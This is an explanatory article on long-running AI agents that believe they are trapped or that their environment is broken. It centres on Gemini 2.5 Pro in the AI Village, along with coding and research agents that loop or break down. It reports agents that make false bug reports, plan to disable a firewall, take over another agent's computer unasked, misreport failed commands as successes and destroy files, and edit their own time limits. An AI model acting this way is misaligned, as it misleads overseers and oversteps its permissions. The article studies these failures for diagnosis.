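# AI agents that believe they are trapped: loops, breakdowns and talk of escape in long runs, and what causes them

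## What is a long-running agent, and what can it know about its own situation?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues note in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) that the work such agents can sustain has grown from minutes to hours in two years. Some deployments last far longer. The AI Village is an experiment that gives several models a computer each, internet access and a shared chat. One of its agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has run for over 1,427 hours, or about 59 days without a break, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*.

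In some long runs, the agent loses track of its situation. It repeats one action to no effect, decides that its computer is broken or controlled by someone hostile, or writes that it is trapped and needs rescue. To work out whether such a statement is true and why the model produced it, a reader needs to know what text reaches the model, what is lost from that text during the run, and who can end the run.

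### One agent fixing one test

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It runs the model's tools, builds its input, keeps its memory and determines whether to call it again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, follows a small job from start to finish. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file named auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request, standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, since the model cannot, and three fail.

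The harness now appends the model's request and the command's output to the earlier text and sends all of it to the model again. The model's second reply is a request to read two files, the faulty one and its tests. After the harness adds their contents, the third reply requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix. It contains no tool request, so the harness treats the job as finished.

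*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes nearly the same procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each request to the model is stateless, meaning that the server doesn't rely on a stored record of the run, so the harness sends the whole history again every time. If each cycle adds about *k* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the *n*th request carries about *nk* of them, and a run of *N* cycles sends roughly *kN*²/2 in total. Engineers mostly worry about the cost, but resending the history also affects what the agent can know about its situation. A sentence the model wrote in its third cycle, even a wrong diagnosis, is still part of its input in the three-hundredth unless something removes it.

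### What the agent reads, and what it loses

A model's context is everything it receives at one step: the instructions, the tool descriptions, its own earlier output and all the results so far. Every model has a context window, a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call, and a single command with long output can use up thousands. A run of many hours will hit the limit, so the harness has to discard some of the context.

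The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and advises them to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request. A more drastic remedy is the context reset, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff note. In a post on multi-hour coding runs, Anthropic says it once needed resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. The habit, sometimes called "context anxiety", had largely gone in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, though the task was the same. It is a mild early case of an agent acting on an estimate of its own circumstances.

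The third device is persistent memory, which consists of notes that the agent writes for itself and that remain after its context is lost. The AI Village agents keep such notes. Those on AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page give the agent's name, its current goal with a starting date of November 11, 2026, its literary works and its main collaborators. After a reset, an agent knows its own past from notes like these and from whatever files or logs it can still open. If a note records a fault that never existed, the agent starts its next session with that fault as part of its history.

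Nijkamp and colleagues report a ten-day run that depended on such files, in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. From outside it looked like a single agent working for ten days, but it was a long series of short sessions connected by files. A timer activated the supervising model 211 times, and its context was wiped or rebuilt 47 times. The harness therefore required everything the agent needed to be saved outside its context. The model began each session by reading a checkpoint file and could not close the session until it had written the next one. This worked, but it is one campaign on one task, and the researchers offer it as an existence proof.

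For this reason, the term "long-running" is less informative than it seems. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that people often run together: the number of steps a task needs, which is a property of the task; the amount of text a model can take in at once, which is a property of the model; and whether information survives from one session to the next, which is a property of the whole system. An agent can work through a very long task with a short context window if its harness summarises aggressively enough, and it can have an enormous context window but keep nothing from one session to the next.

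### Who decides that the run is over

A stopping condition is a rule that determines when a run is finished or should be abandoned. In the auth.ts example, the run ended when the model stopped asking for tools. The harness can also impose a stopping condition. Anthropic's kit lets a developer cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have halted the example before the edit. Both caps are off by default. According to the documentation, this is fine for well-defined tasks, but open-ended ones, such as a request to improve a whole codebase, can run long.

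Many developers now put a second cycle around the first. Armin Ronacher's *The Coming Loop* (2026) describes harnesses that treat the model's announcement that it is done as a signal for another program to check. If the check fails, that program can send a further message, continue the session or start a new one with altered context. The model can therefore declare the work finished, or hopeless, and be called again. The harness of Nijkamp and colleagues kept a worker session from ending while a job in its care was still running, because an early exit had left expensive hardware idle. With such a guard, an agent that has nothing useful left to do may have no way to stop, and its stopping condition may be in a program it cannot see.

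### Confinement as a fact

Most developers of coding agents run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, the rules for when the agent must stop and ask a person before crossing it. The operating system enforces the boundary on every program the agent starts.

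Agents are confined partly for security. An agent reads web pages and files written by strangers, and some of that text may contain planted instructions, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because a hijacked agent could use an open network to send out a user's secret keys, or use open files to break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Confinement is also convenient. People who must approve every command soon approve without reading, and in Anthropic's internal use sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. These limits are a large part of why an agent can work for hours unsupervised.

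An agent that reports "I cannot reach the network" may be right. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install software, but the agent then runs offline unless the user has chosen otherwise. The agent can therefore find recently downloaded packages on a machine that cannot download anything. Its search tool may still return web results, because by default these come from an index that OpenAI has stored in advance. An agent that can search the web but not download files could easily mistake the restriction for a malfunction.

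The agent knows about these limits only through text. According to Bolin, the Codex harness adds a message before the user's first request that describes file permissions, network access and the folders the agent may write to. Another message gives the current folder and the type of command line. If the settings change during the run, the harness appends a new message. An agent whose harness doesn't provide this information has to infer its limits from which actions fail.

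An agent that says "Someone is keeping me here" is claiming more than one that says "I cannot reach the network". The first statement is partly true, since a person did configure the sandbox. But it also implies that the limits are aimed at this agent, that it has somewhere else to go, and that someone is stopping it from going there. A refused connection is no evidence for any of that. The same default settings block the connection in every run, including runs in which the agent notes that it is offline and carries on with the files it has.

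### Wrong click or broken button

The difficulty extends to everything an agent does, because a tool result is all it learns about what happened. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, describes every tool the same way: a name and an input go in, and a string of text comes back. When the isolated machine holding an agent's files failed, the harness reported this to the model as a tool error. A blocked action returns a rejection message instead of a result, and a mistyped command also returns an error message. If the message is vague, the model has to guess which of these has occurred.

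Human engineers have had the same problem, even with better tools. In an early version of the service, Anthropic's staff could watch a stuck session only through a stream of events, and a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed machine "all presented the same". Someone had to open a command line inside the machine to tell them apart.

Agents that operate a screen with a mouse pointer face a sharper version. Suppose the agent clicks a little to the left of a "Publish" button. The next screenshot shows the page unchanged. Had the click landed on a button that was really broken, the screenshot would have looked the same. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, makes the predicament exact:

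P(broken | no change) / P(misclick | no change) = [P(no change | broken) / P(no change | misclick)] × [P(broken) / P(misclick)]

The fraction in the first square brackets is close to 1 because either fault would leave the page unchanged. The screenshot therefore barely changes the odds, and the agent's conclusion depends on what it was inclined to assume beforehand. Clicking the same spot ten more times adds little, since each click multiplies the odds by another factor close to 1. The agent can learn more from an action whose result would differ between the two explanations, such as using the keyboard to press the button or trying the same kind of click on a button known to work.

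This happened in the AI Village. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and the project's staff annotated, the agent complains that a bug had made a "Publish" button unresponsive. The staff attributed most of the bugs it reported to its own misclicks and wrongly filled fields. They also confirmed that the software behind its terminal did have a fault at one point, so not all of its complaints were mistaken.

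### What "belief" means here

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models believe anything. Here, "belief" means a claim about the world that an agent states and acts on, and implies nothing about experience. An agent that writes that its terminal is dead but keeps using it does not hold that belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly uses "quasi-belief" to describe how a system behaves while leaving open whether it has a mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that the term is too broad, because by that standard ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. The essay holds that philosophers must eventually settle which systems have real beliefs and desires. Diagnosing a stuck run requires some assurance that an agent's statements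 predict its actions, but it doesn't require an answer to that question.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers reflect a consistent degree of belief. They used three fields: kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. In each field, they asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used that number to predict its other answers. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This result supports describing strong models as having beliefs. It doesn't show that those beliefs stay coherent over a week of work, because the questions were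 short and each concerned a yes-or-no fact.

There is some reason to doubt that they do. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shifted as it reasoned, which suggests tying a belief to a particular run and its context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. A model that says "I am trapped" may therefore be continuing a story, which is why the definition requires action as well as words.

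### False belief, loop, boundary crossing

Three different events can hide behind a headline about a trapped AI.

An agent has a false belief about its environment when it states and acts on an untrue claim about its computer or surroundings. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that a "Publish" button was broken when its own clicks were missing it.

An agent is in a loop when it repeats the same words or actions without making progress on its task. Windows Central cites a user who said they walked away while Gemini was working in the code editor Cursor, and that it got stuck repeating itself.

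A real boundary crossing occurs when an agent reaches a file, program or network that its sandbox was meant to block. For example, an agent with permission to write in one folder might alter a system file and gain a network connection. Such failures have happened. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures at Anthropic's trust boundaries, and along outbound routes it had permitted, led the company to revise its designs.

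Any of the three can occur without the others. An agent can repeat a command while describing its machine accurately, and it can make a crossing without talking of escape. Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help as a "trapped AI", but it used an internet connection it had been given, so this was not a crossing. Researchers also speak of a breakdown, or meltdown, when coherent work gives way to incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant output; a breakdown may include a false belief, a loop, or both. Loops, false beliefs and crossings are detected in different ways. A loop is visible in the transcript, but finding a false belief requires checking the agent's claim against the machine, and a crossing leaves traces in system and network logs, whatever the agent wrote about it.

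## What happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro decided it was trapped?

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the AI Village on 24 April 2025, about three weeks after the nonprofit Sage started the experiment, and was still there in late November 2026. It repeatedly concluded that its computer was broken or under attack, and more than once retracted that conclusion. Most of the record is public, so this is the best-documented case of an agent losing track of its situation.

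Each agent in the AI Village has a Linux computer and a Google account, and receives a new screenshot after every click or command, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping, adds this to the agent's notes and starts a fresh session. If the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over even when staff set a new goal.

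Staff do little beyond posting a goal, usually each Monday, and perhaps one to four more messages during the week. The agents work only on weekdays, for two hours a day at first and four by June 2026, so Gemini's 1,427 hours accumulated over fourteen months.

### The plea of July 2025

On 26 June 2025, staff told four agents to each open a merchandise store and compete to make the most profit. According to AI Digest, in the previous week Gemini had accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support, lost the account, and spent three days debugging the Firefox browser.

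Gemini's own account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, describes the failures that followed: a drawing program opened whenever it tried to proceed, its home folder became inaccessible, then its terminal broke, and then its browser. On 9 July it tried to email for help and reported that Gmail had glitched too. Seven minutes later it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post an article without verifying an email address. Telegraph was not an unusual choice, since Claude Opus 4 was using it to advertise its shop.

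Carrigan's post *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* uses "trapped" in a narrow sense. In the passages it reprints, Gemini writes that system failures have put it out of the competition, that its rivals are pulling ahead, and that it can't contact the administrators. It blames "a fundamentally broken environment" and asks for a human to step in. The aim is to get the computer repaired so that it can go on selling T-shirts, and Gemini doesn't ask in these passages to be let out of anything.

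Some of Gemini's claims were false and easy to check. It wrote that it was completely isolated, but it had already emailed the Village helpdesk and ignored the reply. It wrote that it could not compete, but its shop had been open for only about a week, according to the staff's timeline. AI Digest's published results show that it finished the contest with four orders, $106 in revenue and $22 in profit, and it expressed surprise that it had sold anything. The staff found that its computer problems were mostly misclicks, apart from the one real terminal fault.

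Two people, Zak and Larissa Schiavo, joined the chat the next day. Zak found that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places because it was not properly using a tool that looks up a button's position on the screen. (The harness now includes an instruction, for Gemini agents only, to use that tool before every click.) The two also restarted the whole computer, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the advice.

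Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* reproduces part of the conversation. When Schiavo asked Gemini how it was feeling, it said it was relieved to have a working terminal and anxious about the time it had lost. She warned against taking this at face value and suggested that the model may have learned in training that the words "help me" often bring someone who improves the output. That explains the Telegraph post without assuming that Gemini was distressed, but it explains the ignored email less well, because the helpdesk's reply was the help Gemini had asked for.

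In the official summary of this contest, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Gemini never managed to list a product. The organisers' own sales figures show that it did. Claude seems to have taken Gemini's complaints as fact. Models also wrote the summaries of later Village goals, which carry a label warning that they may be inaccurate. For some events in 2026, these summaries are the only detailed account.

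### Waiting, and naming the bugs

Gemini also got into loops. When something blocked it, it posted near-identical messages beginning "I will wait", hundreds of times according to AI Digest. In one, it observed that it was in a loop and that the only way out was "to act, not talk", but it ended the message with "I will wait." An agent can get into a loop like this without holding a false belief, since Gemini could describe what it was doing accurately and keep doing it.

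In late September 2025, staff asked the agents to spend a week giving each other "therapy" for their recurring problems. After a nudge about repetitive messages, Gemini stayed silent for more than 100 minutes on one day and more than 175 on the next, which was nearly all of the Village's daily session, then three hours long. Gemini still sometimes sent several messages announcing that it was waiting silently.

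Gemini's bug reports also became more systematic. Kozobarich and Horwitz, enthusiasts with no tie to the project, followed this closely in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, field notes from February 2026 that they describe as far from rigorous. Gemini gave its failures names such as "The Schrodinger's Repository" and "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". It led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they recorded 26 bugs. When the goal was to write a Substack newsletter, it posted 17 times, and two of the posts were titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

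One entry in the catalogue began when Gemini started seeing a chat icon on its toolbar that wasn't there. When it clicked where it thought the icon was, the calculator opened, and it recorded this as the "chat-to-calculator bug". It also reported receiving messages through the imaginary icon, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

In September 2025, during a week that staff had set aside for debates, the agents rechecked the bugs they had reported and could not reproduce 48 percent of them. This is a rough check. The figure comes from another model-written summary, and it can overstate or understate the share of false reports, because a real fault may be intermittent and an agent that makes the same mistake every time will reproduce a "bug" that doesn't exist.

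On 9 December 2025, Day 252 of the experiment, the Village's director, Adam Binksmith, told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this completely. It recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and described all its terms for failures as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

The change lasted ten days at most. The next goal was a chess tournament, and on its last day, 19 December, Gemini wrote to the helpdesk about "game-breaking bugs". Staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds, since there was so little time left. Gemini called their conduct "deeply disappointing" and withdrew. Pillay (2026), in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities*, an article for TIME, writes that it then appointed itself the Village's historian and chronicled the tournament as a "slow-motion train wreck". According to AI Digest's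 *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, the other agents constantly mistook their own errors for faults in the chess website, until most of them gave up the graphical interface and played through code.

Several of the most striking lines in these accounts come from Gemini's displayed reasoning, which is weaker evidence than it looks. In one contest, Gemini congratulated two rival agents in the chat while its displayed reasoning described them as "smug bastards". Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model was paraphrasing Gemini's real chain of thought. They point to a sudden change of voice, including a new habit of using the phrase "easy peasy", and to passages that open with a reminder to play the part of Gemini 2.5. Pillay notes that AI companies sometimes replace a model's reasoning with a summary by another model. The organisers' wording also supports the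 suspicion, since Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* refers to reviewing 109,000 chain-of-thought "summaries".

After the change of voice, the displayed reasoning often described a problem as a simple misclick, while Gemini kept reporting platform failures in its chat messages and memory. Kozobarich and Horwitz wonder whether Gemini knew that it was misclicking and chose to report something else. Nobody can tell without the original reasoning. But Gemini's chat messages, notes and actions were consistent with each other. For instance, it withdrew from the tournament, which it would have had no reason to do if it were only venting. Judged by what it said and did, Gemini believed that its environment was broken.

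### Did the other agents catch it?

Kozobarich and Horwitz's most serious claim is that the belief spread. They say the Claude agents, normally the steadiest in the Village, were "gradually" drawn in by confident, technical-sounding talk of bugs, until they stopped trusting their own observations and no longer attempted tasks they could do. At various times agents came to think the administrators were gaslighting them. Once, they wrongly agreed that staff had not spoken to them for two months.

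Tekofsky, who helps run the Village, reports that Gemini's claims of broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Pillay says much the same, but he interviewed Tekofsky for his article, so his account is probably not independent.

The other agents were also misclicking and could have reached the same conclusion without Gemini's influence. During the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that would not work. It tried other platforms and searched the browser's developer console before a viewer pointed out that its store name was too long. When several agents struggle with the same websites and all report bugs, it is hard to tell whether one influenced the others. Nobody has compared the bug reports of agents that could read Gemini's messages with those of agents that could not.

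Another episode shows more clearly that a false claim can spread through the agents' group chat. While the agents were planning an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent accepted that the list existed, and they lost more than eight hours to the mistake. Separate agents wouldn't each invent the same list, so the belief must have passed from o3 to the others. This makes the account of Gemini's influence credible, even though the evidence for it is only anecdotal.

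Memory helps such claims last. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its action log. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, such as "the button is broken". The coordinates of the missed click are gone, so whoever reads the summary next has nothing to check the claim against.

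### The manifesto

By June 2026, Gemini believed that someone was working against it, whereas in the Telegraph post of July 2025 it had thought that its machine had failed. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" recording what it called "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", and it built a simulation so that others could experience the attack.

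AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, covers the week before the staff stepped in. According to the summary, Gemini never played the text adventure game it had been assigned, and it documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times. It then began installing Hyphanet, a peer-to-peer network designed to resist censorship, to publish the manifesto there. When it had trouble with the installation, it blamed a "Total System Lockdown". It kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken" in its messages.

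### The intervention of 22 June 2026

This time the staff turned to the other agents for help. Shoshannah Tekofsky moved everyone into one chat room and asked them to help Gemini by giving advice or, when it wanted them to, operating its computer remotely. She also told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real". Fifteen models joined the room.

Gemini 2.5 Pro welcomed them as reinforcements and asked for help getting past a network blockade. According to the AI Village blog, GPT-5.1 was reluctant to lose its progress in a game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be mistaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro took control of its predecessor's computer without asking.

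At about this point Gemini searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", a graphical tool for changing a Linux machine's firewall rules. The search worked, which could have been taken as a sign that there was no network blockade. Gemini instead announced that it had beaten the blockade, and that the adversary's filter must therefore go by keywords, so a specific enough query could get past it. On this reasoning, both failed and successful searches confirm the blockade, so no search result could count as evidence against it.

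Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it would now dismantle the firewall. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised it not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried using therapeutic language, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited half a minute and then told Gemini 2.5 Pro bluntly that the adversary did not exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a game as a distraction. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that they were all responding at once and suggested that they wait for an answer.

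Gemini then proposed to prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall program that its developers abandoned long ago. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but wouldn't touch the firewall, and pointed out that Firestarter was the wrong tool anyway. Opus 4.6 answered the apparent evidence from Firestarter by explaining that the blocked connections it listed were incoming ones to ports 21, 22 and 113, which an ordinary firewall routinely blocks.

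The agents then asked for two tests before anyone changed anything:

- **curl**, a command that fetches a web address and either returns the content or reports an error. It succeeded.
- **apt-get with the simulate option**, which works out what installing a program would involve without installing it. It finished with no errors.

Gemini wrote that together these "conclusively" disproved the blockade, and that it was "formally retracting" its hostile-adversary framework. The first test deserves most of the credit for the retraction, although a simulated installation can succeed without a network connection because it relies on package lists already stored on the machine. Better evidence came minutes later, when Gemini's machine installed the Java software that Hyphanet needs and downloaded the Hyphanet installer at 8.33 megabytes per second. GPT-5.4 had also checked the Hyphanet download page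 and found that it loaded normally.

The published accounts differ on how long this took. The AI Village blog says nine minutes. AI Digest's page puts Tekofsky's message at 16:00 and the exchange about the tests at 17:04, which suggests more than an hour, and gives about three hours for everything from the blockade to a working Hyphanet site. The first two figures can probably be reconciled. According to Binksmith, the agents' day began at 10am Pacific time that June, which is 17:00 in UTC, the time zone the page appears to use. If the message was posted an hour before the agents started work, Gemini was persuaded between 17:04 and 17:21, when the installer was already running. Nine minutes fits inside that window, but this is an inference from timestamps, and the blog doesn't say when its count begins.

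During the installation, several agents typed into Gemini's terminal at the same time, garbling each other's commands, until Claude Opus 4.7 told all but one of them to stop. Hyphanet was running by 17:36. Gemini had wanted the network for the manifesto, but used it to publish a page called "A New Doctrine", which documented its retraction.

One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, overstepped its permission that day by taking over another agent's computer unasked. It used a remote connection that staff had meant for when Gemini 2.5 Pro wanted help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had intended to take down a firewall because of a false belief, but advice from other models stopped it. That advice came through the group chat, which may have spread the bug stories in 2025. The chat may have helped this time partly because the agents had been told in the kickoff message that Gemini was struggling and that they should keep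 to their own judgement. They had no such warning in the earlier episodes.

### What lasted

According to the blog, Gemini's notes contained the full correction at the end of the day and still had it a week later. The blog reports that Gemini accepted its goals again and tried to meet them, but was no better at meeting them than before. In the blog's words, "Instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug," and most of the bugs were still misclicks. The blog also describes Gemini's mood as improved, which can only mean that it wrote more cheerfully.

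Two days after the retraction, Gemini spent nearly a whole session posting identical SOS messages about a text-encoding error. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) attributes this to a frozen computer. GPT-5.2 passed the message on, and an administrator came to help. If the computer really had frozen, Gemini was right about its situation even though it was stuck in a loop. Discounting such an agent's reports is therefore risky, because this time a person did have to come and look.

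Over the following months, Gemini's theory of an adversary gave way to more ordinary complaints. AI Digest's running profile of Gemini, also written by a model, says the June retraction "didn't hold for long", but its later examples are mostly minor. Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished because it had misread a list. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its way of testing them was flawed. The profile says some of Gemini's browser and text-input problems were real, but that it should have checked before blaming the tools. A note in memory could stop Gemini from naming an enemy, but it didn't make Gemini test a button before reporting it or click more accurately.

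It is unclear how much of this behavior comes from the model and how much from the notes it has been reading since 2025. In an interview, Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says that the Claude agents don't behave like this. They use nearly the same harness, which suggests the model is the cause. But in her 2025 report, she observes that Gemini had logged so many interface errors in its memory that it came to expect the next misclick to be a system fault too, and she asks whether a fresh copy would do the same. The Village can't settle this with its one Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has one memory. Its staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months to test their harness, and the obvious next experiment would be to run a second Gemini with empty notes.

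## What have coding and research agents done when they got stuck?

In the summer of 2025, several people who used Gemini to write software reported that it had broken down too, though their copies had none of the Village agent's notes. Coding cases are easier to diagnose than a struggling T-shirt shop. The job is narrow and a test shows whether the agent has finished it, so one can often tell what went wrong first.

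### Gemini blames itself

In June 2025 Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot of Gemini giving up on a programming problem. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) reproduces the text. Gemini wrote that the code and the test were cursed and that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. It said it was deleting the project and advised the user to find a more competent assistant. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. The screenshot's text ends before any deletion.

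The better-known session took place in Cursor, where a Reddit user had left Gemini running unattended. According to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, it was working on a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) reports that Gemini first called itself cautiously optimistic about fixing a bug, then failed repeatedly and began to berate itself. It predicted that it would end up in an institution. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, and eventually all possible and impossible universes. Then it repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. The breakdown began before the loop, while each sentence still differed a little from the last.

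Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August. Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and that the company had shipped partial fixes over the previous month. Neither statement gives a cause, so the fault could have been in the model or in the software around it. "Infinite looping" describes the 86 repetitions better than the self-reproach that preceded them. The 1 percent figure is an upper limit across all Gemini traffic, much of it presumably short chats, so the rate could be far higher for a coding agent after an hour of failed fixes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates reports of this kind from June to early August 2025.

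A model can get stuck in a loop without expressing despair. In the same June, a customer complained on Google's developer forum, under the title *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated the HTML tag for a line break until it reached its output limit of 65,536 tokens, all of which the customer paid for. This happened within a single reply, not during a failing project or an exchange of apologies with a user, and Google's phrase describes it rather well.

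After a series of failed attempts, the Village's Gemini mostly blamed its computer, while the copies in these coding sessions mostly blamed themselves. The Village agent's notes may explain the difference, but the tasks and harnesses also differed. What an agent blames in such a passage is poor evidence of what actually went wrong.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, who was trying out AI coding, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some project files into a new folder. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, quoting Mashable, describes him as a product lead at a security company who is not a developer.

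An agent's command to create a folder failed. According to AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, the agent carried on as though the folder existed and issued a series of move commands, which overwrote all but one of the files. When the destination folder is missing, a move command can rename the file instead, and each renamed file then replaces the one before it. The agent didn't appear stuck at any step and believed it was making good progress.

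The agent noticed the problem only when it found the project folder empty. In the transcript that Gupta posted as anuraag2601, it wrote that it had misread its move commands as successful and had failed him "completely and catastrophically". This diagnosis was largely right. The agent also wrote that the files were now in an unknown location and that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. The constraints may well have been real, but the agent was probably wrong again about the files, since according to the database most of them no longer existed.

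Gupta's agent destroyed the files while its messages were calm and apologised afterwards, whereas in Haldane's session Gemini reproached itself first and presented the deletion as a consequence. Someone watching Gupta's agent only for distressed language would have noticed the problem too late to stop the deletion.

### The AI Scientist starts itself again

An older case comes from research. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI released in 2024, was an attempt to automate machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes three incidents:

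- In one run, the system wrote a call into its experiment file that launched the system again. The number of Python processes grew out of control until a person stepped in.
- In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the work so far, at every update step. The copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to lengthen the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

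Only the time limit is a case of an agent getting stuck and reacting. The relaunch and the checkpoints are closer to ordinary programming errors that nobody was there to stop. *The AI Scientist* records no intention to survive or spread behind the relaunch, which clogged the machine. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the code in its retelling.

The system also did not break out of anything, since its developers admit that they had put hardly any sandbox around it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the relaunch and storage accounts and again attributes the incidents to the minimal sandboxing. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so these incidents are not a guide to how often a current agent would do the same. They do show how much of the damage can depend on the harness, because a process limit and a disk quota would have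 made both incidents minor.

### Twenty-four or forty-eight

In all these cases, the first trigger has to be inferred from the transcript or from someone's account of it. In another case, the developer could look inside the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model goes back and forth between two answers during training.

The printed example is a geometry problem. The model works out that −½*S* = −12, so *S* = 24, but then writes that the answer is 48. It corrects the error, then writes 48 again. After several rounds, it is writing in capitals. It writes that a demon may have possessed it and, later, that its fingers may be possessed. It correctly derives 24 once more, then submits 48.

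The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed 48, so the model had received higher reward for the wrong number. Anthropic's researchers looked for traces of this with two tools. The first, an attribution graph, traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. It showed that a feature promoting "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem. The second, an activation oracle, describes an internal state in words. Its description of the same stage gave 48 as the standard answer. Both results are consistent with a memorised answer competing with a correct calculation.

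The talk of possession was therefore wrong, but it had some basis. Something other than the model's working was producing the number, and the model couldn't see the reward label that would have explained it. Gemini's belief in an adversary was similar in that both models blamed an outside agent for a real, repeated failure whose cause they couldn't see. We shouldn't read much into the similarity, since one transcript is a single maths answer and the other covers a year of computer use.

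Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with a wrong label, and saw none in ordinary pilot use. It also estimates that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes, which are training attempts followed by a reward. The feature was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, so the estimate doesn't measure how often the model thrashed or wrote in distress. In another example, a frustration feature was active while the model was stuck on an integral that kept reducing to *I* = *I*, though the model wrote that the symmetry was amazing.

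### Rereading, re-editing and waiting

Most stuck coding agents don't write anything so striking. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects, with a limit of 250 steps per run. On one bug in the plotting library matplotlib, Gemini 3.1 Pro used all 250 steps in all five runs. It kept rereading and never edited a file.

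Mehta classes the tasks on which Gemini never submitted anything as abstentions, and credits the model with failing honestly. This seems generous, because an agent that loops until the harness stops it has not decided that it can't fix the bug. A simple check for repeated sequences of three commands flagged all of these tasks, and most of them ran to the step limit.

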